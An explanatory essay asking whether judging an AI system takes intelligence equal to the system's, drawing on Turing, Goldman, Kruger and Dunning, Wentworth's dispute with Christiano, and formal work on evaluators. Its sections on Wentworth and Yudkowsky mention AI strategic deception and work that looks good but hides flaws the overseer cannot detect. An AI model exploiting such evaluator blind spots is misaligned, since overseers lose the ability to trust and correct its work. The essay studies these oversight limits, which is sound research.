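# Does Judging an Artificial Mind Take Intelligence? Human Judges, the Regress of Evaluators, and Training by Trial and Selection

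## What it is to evaluate an intelligent system

Trial and selection is a way to build a capable system without first working out how it should function. The process produces variants, scores them, keeps or reinforces the better ones, and repeats. Animal breeders work this way, evolution does so without a breeder, and current AI systems owe part of their ability to versions of the same process. All of them depend on a judge, which is whatever assigns the scores, whether a person, a model, a program or an event in the world. People disagree about whether a judge can still tell better from worse once the candidates are more intelligent than the judge, and the answer affects how far this kind of training can go.

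### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed making a thinking machine by trial and selection. He wanted a computer that could pass for a human in written conversation, and he first considered writing the program by hand. He doubted that the program would need more than a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers might finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He suggested it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and then educate it.

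Nobody could expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it did better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutation, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection.

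Turing expected an experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, because a mutation that helps a little produces only slightly more surviving offspring over many generations. A person who watches a machine learn can form an opinion of it the same day. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for an improvement to arise by chance. An experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

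In both cases the experimenter's intelligence saves time. Turing did not claim that selection fails without it, and he could hardly have done so, since his model was evolution, which had produced human beings with no experimenter present. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, likewise describes natural selection as simpler than a human brain and correspondingly slower and less efficient. A later version of Turing's thought is that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should manage it fairly soon. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, object that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves on planets like theirs, so the human case is weak evidence that the feat is easy. Their objection concerns how much searching the feat takes, and it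 doesn't change the fact that selection without an intelligent judge has succeeded at least once.

Selection also appears inside the education of a single child machine. Turing described a machine in which events that shortly precede a punishment signal become less likely to recur, while those that precede a reward signal become more likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered the method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He thought rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching, because each carries so little information. He added that the teacher will often know very little about what goes on inside the pupil, which leaves behaviour as the thing to judge. He described learning in general as a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)", a definition that allows for a judge that is not a person.

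### Variants, judge, score and rule

Every process of this kind has four parts: a supply of variants, a judge, a score that expresses the judge's verdict, and a rule for keeping or reinforcing what scores well.

| Process | Variants | Judge | Score | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Organisms with different genes | Life and death in an environment | Number of surviving offspring | Offspring inherit the genes |
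| Turing's search for a child machine | Machines of different design | The experimenter | How well each machine learns | Keep the better design and alter it again |
| Training on human feedback | Different answers from one model | People who rate or compare answers | A rating or a preference | Make well-rated answers more likely |
| Training on formal proofs | Attempted proofs from one model | A program that checks each logical step | Valid or invalid | Make the steps of valid proofs more likely |

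The judge gets most of the attention because, with unlimited computing power, producing candidates is easy and judging them is the bottleneck. A 1997 exchange on the Extropians mailing list, a forum about future technology, illustrates this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked whether a person of normal intelligence, given an arbitrarily powerful computer, could learn in less than a week to program it to achieve superintelligence. Sullivan (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, thought the recipe was already known: try many things, "pick the thing that worked best; repeat". He conceded that the tricks lay in how the system represents ideas and in the selection process. Bostrom (1997) replied in the same thread that with a fitness function, a formula that scores every candidate, even an exhaustive search would work in principle. But inspecting each evolved network by hand would take too long, so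 the person would need a program to decide whether a network is intelligent, and nobody had a formal criterion to put in it.

Much of current AI training is reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, acts in some environment, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* defines the agent's task as learning, from a long run of such experience, how to act so as to accumulate as much reward as possible. The total matters because a move that brings a loss now may bring a gain later, like a sacrifice in chess. A neural network usually learns through many small changes to its weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, and these changes make the actions that led to high reward more probable. The rewards select among the different actions that one system tries, so no variant of the system has to be eliminated.

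The reward can come from almost anywhere. In a board game, it comes from the rules. For language models, Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an expert usually looks at what the agent has done and decides whether it is good, or picks the best of several alternatives. They call this "prejudgement" because the expert decides before anyone has seen the consequences, as when someone approves a cake recipe without having eaten the cake.

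### Producing, solving and verifying

Judging a task takes separate effort from doing it, but discussions of AI testing often conflate the two. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, calls this confusion the "cognitive-judge problem". Testing involves producing a problem, solving it, and verifying the solution, and any of these can be the hardest. Occasionally, producing the problem and verifying the solution take no thought, as when a program generates a random world of blocks and checks whether an agent has survived 1,000 time steps.

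His examples of comparatively easy verification include a theorem and a small, difficult maze. Making a challenging conjecture is hard, and proving it is usually hard too, but checking a finished proof is easier. Designing the maze and escaping it both take skill, but anyone can see whether the robot is out. Checking a translation of a line of poetry is harder, because the judge needs much of the skill and knowledge the translator needed. Checking that a planned trip takes the best route is also hard, because the judge has to consider many alternatives, while checking that the route reaches the destination is much easier. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on what the judge has to establish as well as on the task.

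Discussions of evaluation tend to overlook the need to produce problems, although a tester who runs out of hard questions can no longer test. Hernández-Orallo asks whether people could still find a way out of a chess position when computers cannot. In *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, on recursive self-improvement (an AI building a better AI), Mahoney (2008) claimed that choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. Hernández-Orallo is less strict, noting that a tester can generate problems at random and so need not be more capable than the system under test.

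Mahoney considered a way around the difficulty. A parent program makes a modified copy of itself, and the two compete to the death using problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. The winner should be at least slightly more intelligent on average. But he expected the scheme to fail, because the modified copies would on average be less intelligent than the parent, and the contest would detect intelligence too weakly to make up for this. Selection of any kind can work with a fallible judge, but only if the judge's choices improve the results more than variation worsens them.

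### What people ask of a judge

The simplest kind of evaluation judges a single output, such as whether a proof is valid or a piece of advice is sound. This requires a ground truth, a standard of correctness to compare the output with, and that standard may itself come from people. In image recognition, Hernández-Orallo's example, people supply the labels, so a program that scores better than the average person has only agreed more often with the people who did the labelling, and it is unclear what a score far beyond human vision would mean. In brain cancer diagnosis, the standard is whether the patient develops the disease within, say, five years, regardless of what the experts predicted, so the patient's outcome can show that a program was right and every physician was wrong.

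A judge may instead have to say which of two things is better. Huyen (2025), in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, observes that a listener who could not give a song a numerical score can still say which of two songs is better. She cites a report from the developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, that when the model wrote better than the best human annotators, they could still give useful feedback by comparing two answers. Public leaderboards rank models by combining large numbers of such comparisons. Comparison spares the judge from fixing a scale, but the judge still needs to know enough to choose. Huyen notes that people usually ask a model a mathematical question because they do not know the answer, so offering them two answers to choose from does not help.

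Measuring how intelligent a system is requires much more than either. Bostrom pointed out that a fixed intelligence test such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles, would not work as a selection criterion, because it would lead to a network that could solve those puzzles and nothing else. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) notes that many established tests also treat human intelligence as the upper bound and measure how close a machine comes to it. Scores above the human range do not solve the measurement problem. Hernández-Orallo cites a program that reached the maximum of 999,990 points at Pac-Man, against about 266,330 for the best human play. The program's score is nearly four times as high, but this ratio does not measure how much more capable the program is, because the game's designers chose the point values arbitrarily.

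A system could even be intelligent without anyone noticing. In the thread Bostrom started, Finney (1997) imagined running Tierra, an artificial-life program in which small pieces of code compete and reproduce, until large organisms appeared. He wrote that there might be human-level intelligences among them even though the person at the screen could not tell where one object ended and another began. Selection would then have produced intelligence that the observer could not measure.

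Trial and selection needs verdicts on outputs, or comparisons, but never a measurement of how intelligent the candidate is. The idea that a lesser mind cannot judge a greater one is most plausible when judging means measuring intelligence, and much of its intuitive appeal comes from that case. People then apply it to the simpler verdicts that training uses. This extension may be sound, but it needs its own argument. In its favor, Huyen remarks that most people can tell when a first grader's solution to a mathematics problem is wrong, while few can do so for doctoral-level work, and this difficulty concerns single outputs.

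### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a human ceiling on training by trial and selection has three premises.

1. Selection needs a judge: a system improves by trial and selection only while something tells its better attempts from its worse ones.
2. Judging intelligence needs intelligence: a judge can do this reliably only if it is at least as intelligent as the candidate.
3. The available judges are human.
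4. Therefore training by selection stops somewhere near the human level.

While the candidates are less capable than the judge, the judge's verdicts reflect real quality, so selection improves the candidates. Once they become more capable than the judge, the verdicts no longer reflect the differences that matter, and selection keeps candidates either at random or because the judge's mistakes favor them.

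The argument depends mostly on its second premise, the parity claim. In 1998 a contributor to the Extropians list asked, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, "How can I judge an intelligence which is greater than my own?" AI testing works from a similar assumption. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that when one AI system evaluates another, people typically expect the evaluator to be the more capable of the two. Huyen notes that under this rule the strongest model has no eligible judge. Replacing the human judges with a better machine therefore leads to a regress of judges, because someone must still establish that the machine judges well.

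People who hold that judging is easier than doing deny the parity claim. They think a judge needs some intelligence, but less than the candidate has, just as a person can recognise a good musician without being able to play. Hernández-Orallo uses that example, but he grants that evaluation may not be simpler than performance in every domain, and he leaves open how much intelligence it takes to test intelligence.

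A more radical view is that selection needs no intelligent judge. It rejects both the parity claim and the premise that the available judges are human, since a game's rules or an organism's death can do the scoring. Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius Dogs*, quoted a summary of a plan by the engineer Eric Drexler in which simple programs must solve problems to get "food", the better solvers leave more descendants, and the programmer steps back. The website If Anyone Builds It makes the related point that natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, and that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which neural networks learn, does not require its users to understand intelligence either. This shows that a builder can do without a theory of intelligence. Whether a builder can also do without an intelligent source of scores depends on what the scores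 must measure.

Silver and Sutton write that reliance on human prejudgement usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because an agent cannot discover strategies that its human rater undervalues. They accept this limit for systems that learn from human verdicts alone, but reject the premise that no other verdicts are available. They propose taking rewards from the environment, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material.

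Those who rely on feedback from many people can accept all three premises for any single judge but deny that the conclusion follows, because a large group may judge better than any of its members. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues against this that ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred highly expert ones, because the less expert evaluators write mostly easy-to-medium questions, on which the strongest systems no longer differ. But this argument is about writing questions, and a group that cannot write a hard question might still be able to verify the answer to one.

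## The case that a judge must match what it judges

### The doctor and the quack

An early version of the parity claim appears in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates and Critias examine the idea that wisdom is a knowledge of knowledge, which would let a wise person tell who knows something and who only claims to. Socrates asks how such a person would tell a true physician from a pretender. He can't question the man about medicine, because a knowledge of knowledge doesn't include medicine. He also can't question him about knowledge in general, because a physician understands only medicine. At best he learns that the man has some kind of knowledge. To find out whether it is medicine, he has to test whether the man speaks truly about health and disease and treats them rightly. Socrates holds that only someone who knows medicine can judge either point, and concludes that the examiner "will only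 know his fellow in art".

The examiner who fails here is assumed to be wise but doesn't know medicine. Plato's claim is therefore narrower than the one people now make about AI, because it requires the judge to match what he judges in one subject, not in overall intelligence. Critias also accepts a step in the argument too easily. Perhaps only a physician can say whether a treatment was well chosen, but a patient's family can see whether he got out of bed.

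The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites this passage and turns it into the problem of how a novice should decide which of two people to believe when both claim to be experts and they contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of his own on the subject, or none he trusts enough to use, and he has no time to become an expert. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. It closely resembles the task of a rater who has to pick the better of two answers from a language model.

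Goldman divides an expert's statements into exoteric ones, which a novice can check, and esoteric ones, which belong to the field and which a novice cannot check. Much of any expert's argument is esoteric, and so is the question of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A novice who tries to judge the argument itself will therefore usually fail, as Plato said. He can still judge the experts, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between two of them: how they perform in argument, how many other experts agree with each, how third parties such as universities rate them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

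### Signs that a novice can read

In a debate, a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a fair but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He trusts quickness and polish much less, since a well-coached witness has both.

Counting heads seems safer, but Goldman shows with a little probability theory that it can be worthless. Let H be the disputed claim. When a novice learns that expert X believes H, he should multiply his odds on H by

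P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the novice should multiply again, this time by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims of this kind and 40% of false ones. X's acceptance of a claim then doubles the odds that it is true. A second expert with the same record who looked into the matter separately doubles them again. But if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1, and so adds nothing. Nor would the agreement of a thousand people like Y. A novice who wants to rely on the number of experts who agree therefore needs some reason to think that Y would have noticed if X had been wrong.

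Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of papers with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for an outsider to detect, because everyone he might ask has it.

Goldman thinks the best evidence may be a track record. Novices can check one, even if they couldn't have worked out the answers themselves, because the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone on the street there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack, and the others can establish this without learning it themselves. Novices can check repairs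 in the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know what will fix it, but he can see that it runs again after the technician's visit. Luck is a poor explanation when there were thousands of possible answers and the expert picked one that worked.

This answers Plato where people can see the results. Goldman himself calls the outcome mixed, because novices often have no track record to consult. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

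The philosopher Neil Levy is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He agrees that Goldman's criteria pick out real marks of reliability, but argues that applying them in a hard case takes the expertise they were meant to replace. A prepared debater from an industry lobby will outshine a climate scientist who debates badly. Agreement among scientists counts only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Scientists rightly rely on one another all the time, so an outsider needs detailed knowledge of the field to tell whether they do so too much. Levy thinks people use such criteria to extend their existing trust to new sources, which works only if that trust was well placed to begin with. His objection has less force in the eclipse case, where nobody has to assess anyone's reasoning. He also concedes in a footnote that deciding between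 two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, which a defender of strict parity cannot grant.

### Skill at doing and skill at judging

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested a version of the parity claim in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They proposed that the skills that make someone competent in a field are often the same skills that let them recognise competence in it, their own or anyone else's. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it, and for the same reason won't notice when others do.

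Their paper is famous for its findings on self-assessment. In one study, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part of it underlined, and students had to decide whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. On average, students in the lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 10th percentile but put their grammatical ability at the 67th. They thought they had answered an average of 12.9 questions correctly, but got 9.2 right. Students in the top quarter slightly underestimated how they ranked against their classmates.

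A less famous follow-up by Kruger and Dunning bears more directly on the parity claim. Four to six weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top returned to the laboratory. Each received five tests completed by other students, chosen to reflect the range of scores in the class, and estimated how many answers on each were right. The correlation between a grader's estimates and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the top students and 0.37 for the bottom ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across all five tests, the bottom students were off by 17.4 questions and the top students by 9.2.

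Skill at grammar clearly helped people judge grammar. But under the parity claim, a judge's verdicts should also stop being reliable once the candidate is better than the judge. The class averaged 13.3 correct answers, so the weak graders were mostly grading people who had beaten them, yet their estimates still rose and fell with the true scores to some extent. This happened even though being judges gave them almost no advantage, since a grader with no answer key can mark a multiple-choice question only by answering it. The groups were small, and each correlation is rough because it rests on only five tests per grader.

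Kruger and Dunning got a stronger result by changing people's competence. They gave 140 students ten Wason selection tasks, logic problems in which one must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 problems on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then read a short packet on how to test such rules, while the other half spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Afterwards, everyone marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had read the packet judged 9.3 of their ten answers accurately on average, while those who had not judged 3.5 accurately, fewer than expected from tossing a coin.

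Most of the criticism of this work concerns the self-assessments. When two measurements are imperfectly related, people at the extreme of one tend to be less extreme on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. Since a low test score is partly bad luck, people with low scores will on average rate themselves higher than they scored, even if they are no worse than others at judging themselves. Most people also think they are better than average. As Scientific American explains, the lowest scorers in one comparison thought they had beaten 62% of their peers, and the highest scorers thought they had beaten 68%. These estimates are close, so the large gap at the bottom arises mainly because the lowest scorers had in fact beaten only about 12.5%.

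Kruger and Dunning knew about regression and ran the logic experiment partly to rule it out, since a packet that people read after a test cannot change how lucky they were on it. Dunning has since replied to critics, in The Psychologist, that the effect shrinks but survives when researchers sort students by their earlier grades instead of by the test itself. The critics answered on the British Psychological Society's website that statistical artefacts, not differences in self-insight, produce the pattern. The reanalyses are also disputed. In one study, people misjudged their own intelligence by the same amount at every level of intelligence, but Hiller (2023) argues in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that this result probably comes from a choice the researchers made in recoding their data.

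None of this much weakens the finding about grading, which comes from comparing graders' estimates of other people's work with the true scores and doesn't depend on how the graders ranked themselves. The logic experiment matters because ten minutes of reading, which can hardly have made anyone more intelligent, turned very bad judges of these problems into very good ones.

### Buyers who do not know what to look for

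In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) makes the case using everyday purchases. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people actually want. One popular plan is to delegate much of this work to AI systems and check what they produce. Wentworth thinks the plan appeals to people because they believe, as he says the researcher Paul Christiano does, that solutions are generally easy to verify.

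Wentworth argues that if he picked a random object in his house, such as a keyboard, a refrigerator or a pair of flip-flops, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Because he hadn't noticed the flaw, it didn't affect what he bought, so the manufacturer had no reason to remove it. One of his examples is a sore neck. A chair, a desk and a screen can each seem fine and still hold the head at a bad angle. The user adjusts without thinking, the pain comes hours later, and it takes some investigation to connect the pain to the angle.

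This is trial and selection with a human judge. Buyers choose among variants, and manufacturers make more of what sells. Wentworth argues that this process improves only what buyers can see. He expects that people who hand research to AI systems will likewise get work that looks good but falls short in ways they didn't know to look for.

Wentworth's examples also show how narrow Goldman's answer to Plato is. Goldman's novice can see that the air conditioner runs again, but Wentworth and Christiano once argued at length about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are a bad product, even though these machines run and people buy them. In another of Wentworth's cases, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once. Everyone can see that it fails, but a worker who made one connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether he did his job properly,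 because finding the faulty part would be a large project of its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had taken the argument further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. He argued that a system more intelligent than people in some domain will consider options that never occurred to them, so they cannot check its thinking by going over the possibilities themselves. People also only partly understand the world through which its outputs take effect, so they cannot tell from reading a plan whether its consequences will be good. His last step is close to a pure statement of the parity claim, that if people could work out all the effects of a plan in advance, the system that made it would be weaker than they are in that domain.

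The argument is most convincing for plans that people can try only once. A chess player who cannot see why a strong program made a certain move can still see, thirty moves later, that the program won. Trial and selection normally relies on judging results in this way, after they happen. Yudkowsky is concerned about actions whose bad results would leave nobody able to correct them, so people would have to judge those actions beforehand.

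The most frequent objection from readers of Wentworth's post was that he had argued against the wrong claim. Several wrote that Christiano's position is that verifying is *easier* than producing, not that it is *easy*. A person can tell that a chair is comfortable, that a bottle holds water and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper without being able to make any of them. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against this position only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than finding the flaws. One commenter added that Christiano doesn't think delegation is easy in general, and considers it hard to judge whether a job applicant is any good.

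Wentworth accepted that every product has some properties that are easy to check, and that people can safely delegate those. But those properties rarely include everything that matters to the buyer, and for a dangerous system, one omission may be enough to make delegation unsafe. He named as candidates strategic deception and whether a system's idea of "human" extends to new cases as people's does.

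Commenters proposed ways to cope with this. An overseer who suspects an assistant can give it tasks whose results are especially easy to verify. People can also proceed in stages, aligning systems somewhat more capable than themselves and then using those systems to help with the next generation. Another commenter pointed out that reviewers usually know when they cannot follow a piece of work and can reject it or ask for an explanation, so the dangerous errors are the ones they feel sure about. Rejecting everything they cannot follow protects reviewers, but it also restricts the candidate to work they can follow, which brings back the limit that the parity claim predicts.

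Wentworth and his critics did not settle how often the properties that matter are hard to check. He considers this the normal case, while they consider it the exception, and he conceded that testing it would mean costly research into many different things. But his position doesn't depend on the judge being less intelligent than the maker. He expects that the engineers who design such products often know about the flaws, and he thinks an ordinary engineer could find them within his own specialty. The buyer doesn't know where to look, and in some cases can't even say what he is looking for. Wentworth writes that he could not verify a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best for him by his own long-term values, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct.

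### Intelligence relative to an evaluator

Two papers formalize the idea that whether a system counts as intelligent depends on the judge. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) borrows an idea from cryptography. A coin toss is random enough to settle who goes first in a game if the person calling it can only watch the coin, but not if he has sensors that measure how it leaves the hand and a computer that predicts how it will land. Cryptographers therefore call a source of numbers pseudorandom relative to a class of observers if no observer in that class can tell it from a truly random source. The paper proposes treating claims about intelligence in the same way.

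In their framework a capability is a distribution over questions and acceptable answers, and it serves as the ground truth. An evaluator puts questions to something it cannot see inside, each question depending if it likes on the previous answers, and at the end accepts or rejects. The evaluator's power to tell a model *g* from the true capability μ is the difference

|P(evaluator accepts *g*) − P(evaluator accepts μ)|.

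If an evaluator accepts the real thing 95% of the time and the model 93% of the time, the difference is 2 percentage points. Someone who cares only about differences above 5 points would say that the evaluator cannot tell them apart. A more discerning evaluator might accept the same model only 60% of the time.

The full definition compares two learning procedures, one that trains models and one that trains evaluators, each given different examples of the same capability. The first is pseudointelligent relative to the second if, for every capability in some agreed set, the resulting evaluator very probably cannot tell the resulting model from the real capability. A claim of intelligence is therefore incomplete unless the evaluators are specified, and Murty and colleagues recommend that developers who spend more on models also spend more on evaluators.

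This supports part of the parity claim. A weak evaluator's approval means little, and two models that both satisfy it may differ greatly. But the definition sets no minimum strength for the evaluator. Murty and colleagues do not prove how many examples an evaluator needs compared with a model, and leave that to later work. Their simplest evaluator stores a list of questions with their correct answers, asks one at random, and accepts if the reply matches. It understands nothing, yet it can reject a model that would beat most people at the task. However, a model can pass by learning a shortcut that happens to give the right answers.

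### What a judge cannot tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes a judge by the distinctions it can draw. Two possible inputs belong to the same class if the judge cannot tell them apart, so the judge must treat all the inputs in a class alike. Each candidate also has its own classes. One party is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates.

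Suppose there are six inputs and the judge cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, or 5 from 6. The judge gives candidates what Mahran calls an echo test. It sends an input, and the candidate must send back something that looks the same to the judge. If the judge sends 2, for example, it accepts 1 or 2.

| | Inputs it cannot tell apart | Result on the judge's test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | |
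| Candidate P | {2, 3} | Must fail on 2 or on 3 |
| Candidate Q | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | Can pass on every input |
| Candidate R | None | Can pass on every input |

Candidate P confuses 2 with 3, so it gives both the same reply. The judge accepts only 1 or 2 as a reply to 2, and only 3 or 4 as a reply to 3, so P fails at least once if the judge tries both inputs. If P instead replies at random, and its reply is 1 or 2 with probability *p*, then its reply is 3 or 4 with probability at most 1 − *p*. Its chance of passing both times is therefore at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. If the judge sends each input *m* times, P's chance of passing every time is at most 1/4 to the power *m*.

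Candidate Q can tell apart exactly the inputs that the judge can, and candidate R can tell all of them apart. Q can pass by answering 1 for the first pair, 3 for the second and 5 for the third. R can do the same, or it can return each input exactly. The judge cannot tell these two ways of passing apart, because 1 and 2 look the same to it, so the results don't show that R makes finer distinctions than Q.

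Mahran proves that this holds in general. If the judge tries every input, and every class contains a possible reply, then a candidate can pass everywhere only if it is at least as sharp as the judge. Any candidate at least as sharp as the judge can pass any test on which the judge applies one standard within each of its classes, provided each input has an acceptable reply. It may still fail because it cannot work out the right reply. R might fail for such reasons while Q passes, but the extra distinctions that R can draw would not be the cause of the difference in their scores.

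In training, the result can be worse than a tie. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are arguments, the first valid and the second flawed, and the task is now to say which is which. The judge has to accept the same replies for both. If it accepts only "valid", then R, which answers correctly, loses a mark on 2, while Q, which calls both arguments valid, loses none. If it accepts either word, they tie. Under any standard, some candidate that gives both inputs the same answer will score at least as well as R. Selection on these scores therefore doesn't reward R for telling the two apart, and may train it to stop.

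### Distinctions without intelligence

Mahran's result is the best available argument for something like the parity claim, but it concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, not intelligence. A device that copies whatever it receives tells all inputs apart, so it passes the echo test perfectly, but Mahran notes that this is no evidence of competence at any task. Candidate P sorts the six inputs into five classes and the judge sorts them into only three, yet the judge still catches P out. In Mahran's model, most pairs of judge and candidate cannot be ranked on the single scale behind the parity claim, because each can tell apart some inputs that the other cannot, and either could catch the other out.

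A judge can also come to make finer distinctions without becoming cleverer. If the judge in the example has a sheet listing the right answer for each numbered input, and can read the numbers, it can tell 1 from 2 for the purpose of marking and will rank R above Q. The sheet makes it a sharper judge in Mahran's terms, so his result still holds, but the parity claim fails. A clerk with an answer key can rank mathematicians whose work he could never follow. Kruger and Dunning also used a key to score their grammar tests, and a student from the bottom quarter with that key would have graded better than the best students without one.

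Instruments can also let people judge abilities they lack. A timekeeper who cannot run a hundred metres in under twenty seconds can still rank Olympic sprinters, because a stopwatch measures differences too small to see. A judge does not always need to be able to produce what it checks. Anyone can confirm that a program has halted by running it, though no general method can determine beforehand which programs will halt, and automatic checkers score outputs without understanding them. The parity claim is false if taken literally to mean that a judge must be at least as intelligent as the candidate.

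Answer keys and instruments are also limited by the distinctions they can make. A stopwatch that reads to a tenth of a second cannot order two sprinters who finish a hundredth of a second apart. An answer key covers only questions that someone or something has already settled, and the clerk cannot apply it to an unusually worded answer if he can't tell whether that answer means the same as the one on his sheet. Neither a key nor an instrument helps the buyer of a refrigerator who cannot say what would make one best for him. The parity claim comes closest to being true in cases like his, where the judge has only his own perception and knowledge.

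A candidate that passes such a judge on every input draws at least the distinctions the judge draws. The judge cannot tell whether it draws more, because a candidate that draws only those distinctions and one that draws many more can give the same results. For example, a person who rates essays by ear can select against clumsy sentences until none are left. But if he cannot tell a sound argument from a plausible one, his ratings will not favour the essays with sound arguments, however many he reads.

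## Who judges the judge, and where the regress can stop

A logician could discover that the essay rater misses bad arguments by giving him some and seeing which he passes. But the logician may have blind spots too, and it would take another logician to find those. Because a verdict is only as reliable as the judge who gives it, anyone who relies on one seems to need a verdict on the judge, and then a verdict on whoever gave that. Mahran remarks that this regress has no privileged end point, because agents of some kind run every evaluation.

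Researchers who use model judges face this regress in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studies AI agents that improve themselves using a model's verdicts. The study needed reference scores for the quality of code in 54 directories. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. For most of the directories, then, the reported agreement is between the model judge and another model, which the paper calls a real weakness. The judge is checked against the calibrated model, and the calibrated model against the experts. The chain ends there because the researchers took the experts' scores as their standard.

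### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers call the general form of this puzzle the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to Sextus Empiricus, an ancient Greek sceptic. Michel de Montaigne revived it in the sixteenth century. He wrote that we need an instrument to judge whether things are as they appear, a proof to check the instrument, and an instrument to check the proof, so our reasoning is circular.

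In *The Problem of the Criterion*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1982) explains the wheel with a pile of apples. Someone can separate the good apples from the bad because he already knows how each kind looks, feels and tastes. To separate good beliefs from bad ones he needs a method, but methods can be good or bad too. The obvious way to test a method is to check whether it picks out the good beliefs, but anyone who can check that seems not to need the method.

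Chisholm distinguishes three responses. A methodist starts with a method and accepts whatever it yields. John Locke did this when he held that a belief is credible only if it is suitably related to sense experience, and Chisholm complains that Locke never said how he arrived at this rule. The rule also rejected good beliefs, since David Hume applied it more strictly and ended up unable to say whether physical objects exist. A particularist starts with cases he is sure of, such as knowing that this is a hand, and looks for methods that get those cases right. A sceptic holds that neither the cases nor the method can come first, so nobody can tell what, if anything, he knows.

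Chisholm sides with the particularists. He admits that this begs the question, since he assumes what the sceptic denies, but he thinks the other two positions also rest on unsupported assumptions. Later philosophers have looked for a better answer. Coherentists, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, start with both cases and methods and revise each in light of the other until they fit. A sceptic can still object that they took some of their starting beliefs for granted.

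People who test judges are mostly particularists. They collect answers they already know to be right or wrong, and keep the judges that sort them correctly. They are often coherentists too, because when a good judge disagrees with the answer key, a sensible tester checks the key. This method is limited because the collection contains only cases that somebody could settle, and people often want a judge for harder ones. A judge's record on the settled cases is some evidence of how it will do on the harder ones.

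### Events and agreement

Chisholm quotes the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid on a traveller who takes a wrong road without noticing. Once the road has led him to a coal pit, even someone with poor judgement can tell that he made a mistake. An outcome like this can stop the regress because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the road. The later health of the brain cancer patients in Hernández-Orallo's example can stop the regress in the same way.

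Someone still has to decide which events matter. Hernández-Orallo thinks it absurd to make self-driving cars imitate the average human driver when engineers could aim for low accident rates, efficiency and low pollution. Instruments can measure all of these, but people must judge how much extra pollution a slightly safer car would be worth, and others can question that judgement. An event can also come too late to be useful, as Yudkowsky fears for actions that people can try only once.

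Where there is no such event, people often rely on agreement among judges. Goldman's arithmetic showed that a second opinion adds nothing if its holder would have agreed in any case, but judges who see different things do add something. Mahran shows that a group can tell apart any two inputs that at least one member can tell apart, so it can draw finer distinctions than its best member. A new judge improves the group only by separating a pair that everyone else confuses. But the others cannot confirm that distinction, and it may look like an error to them. If the group decides by majority vote, it loses the distinction.

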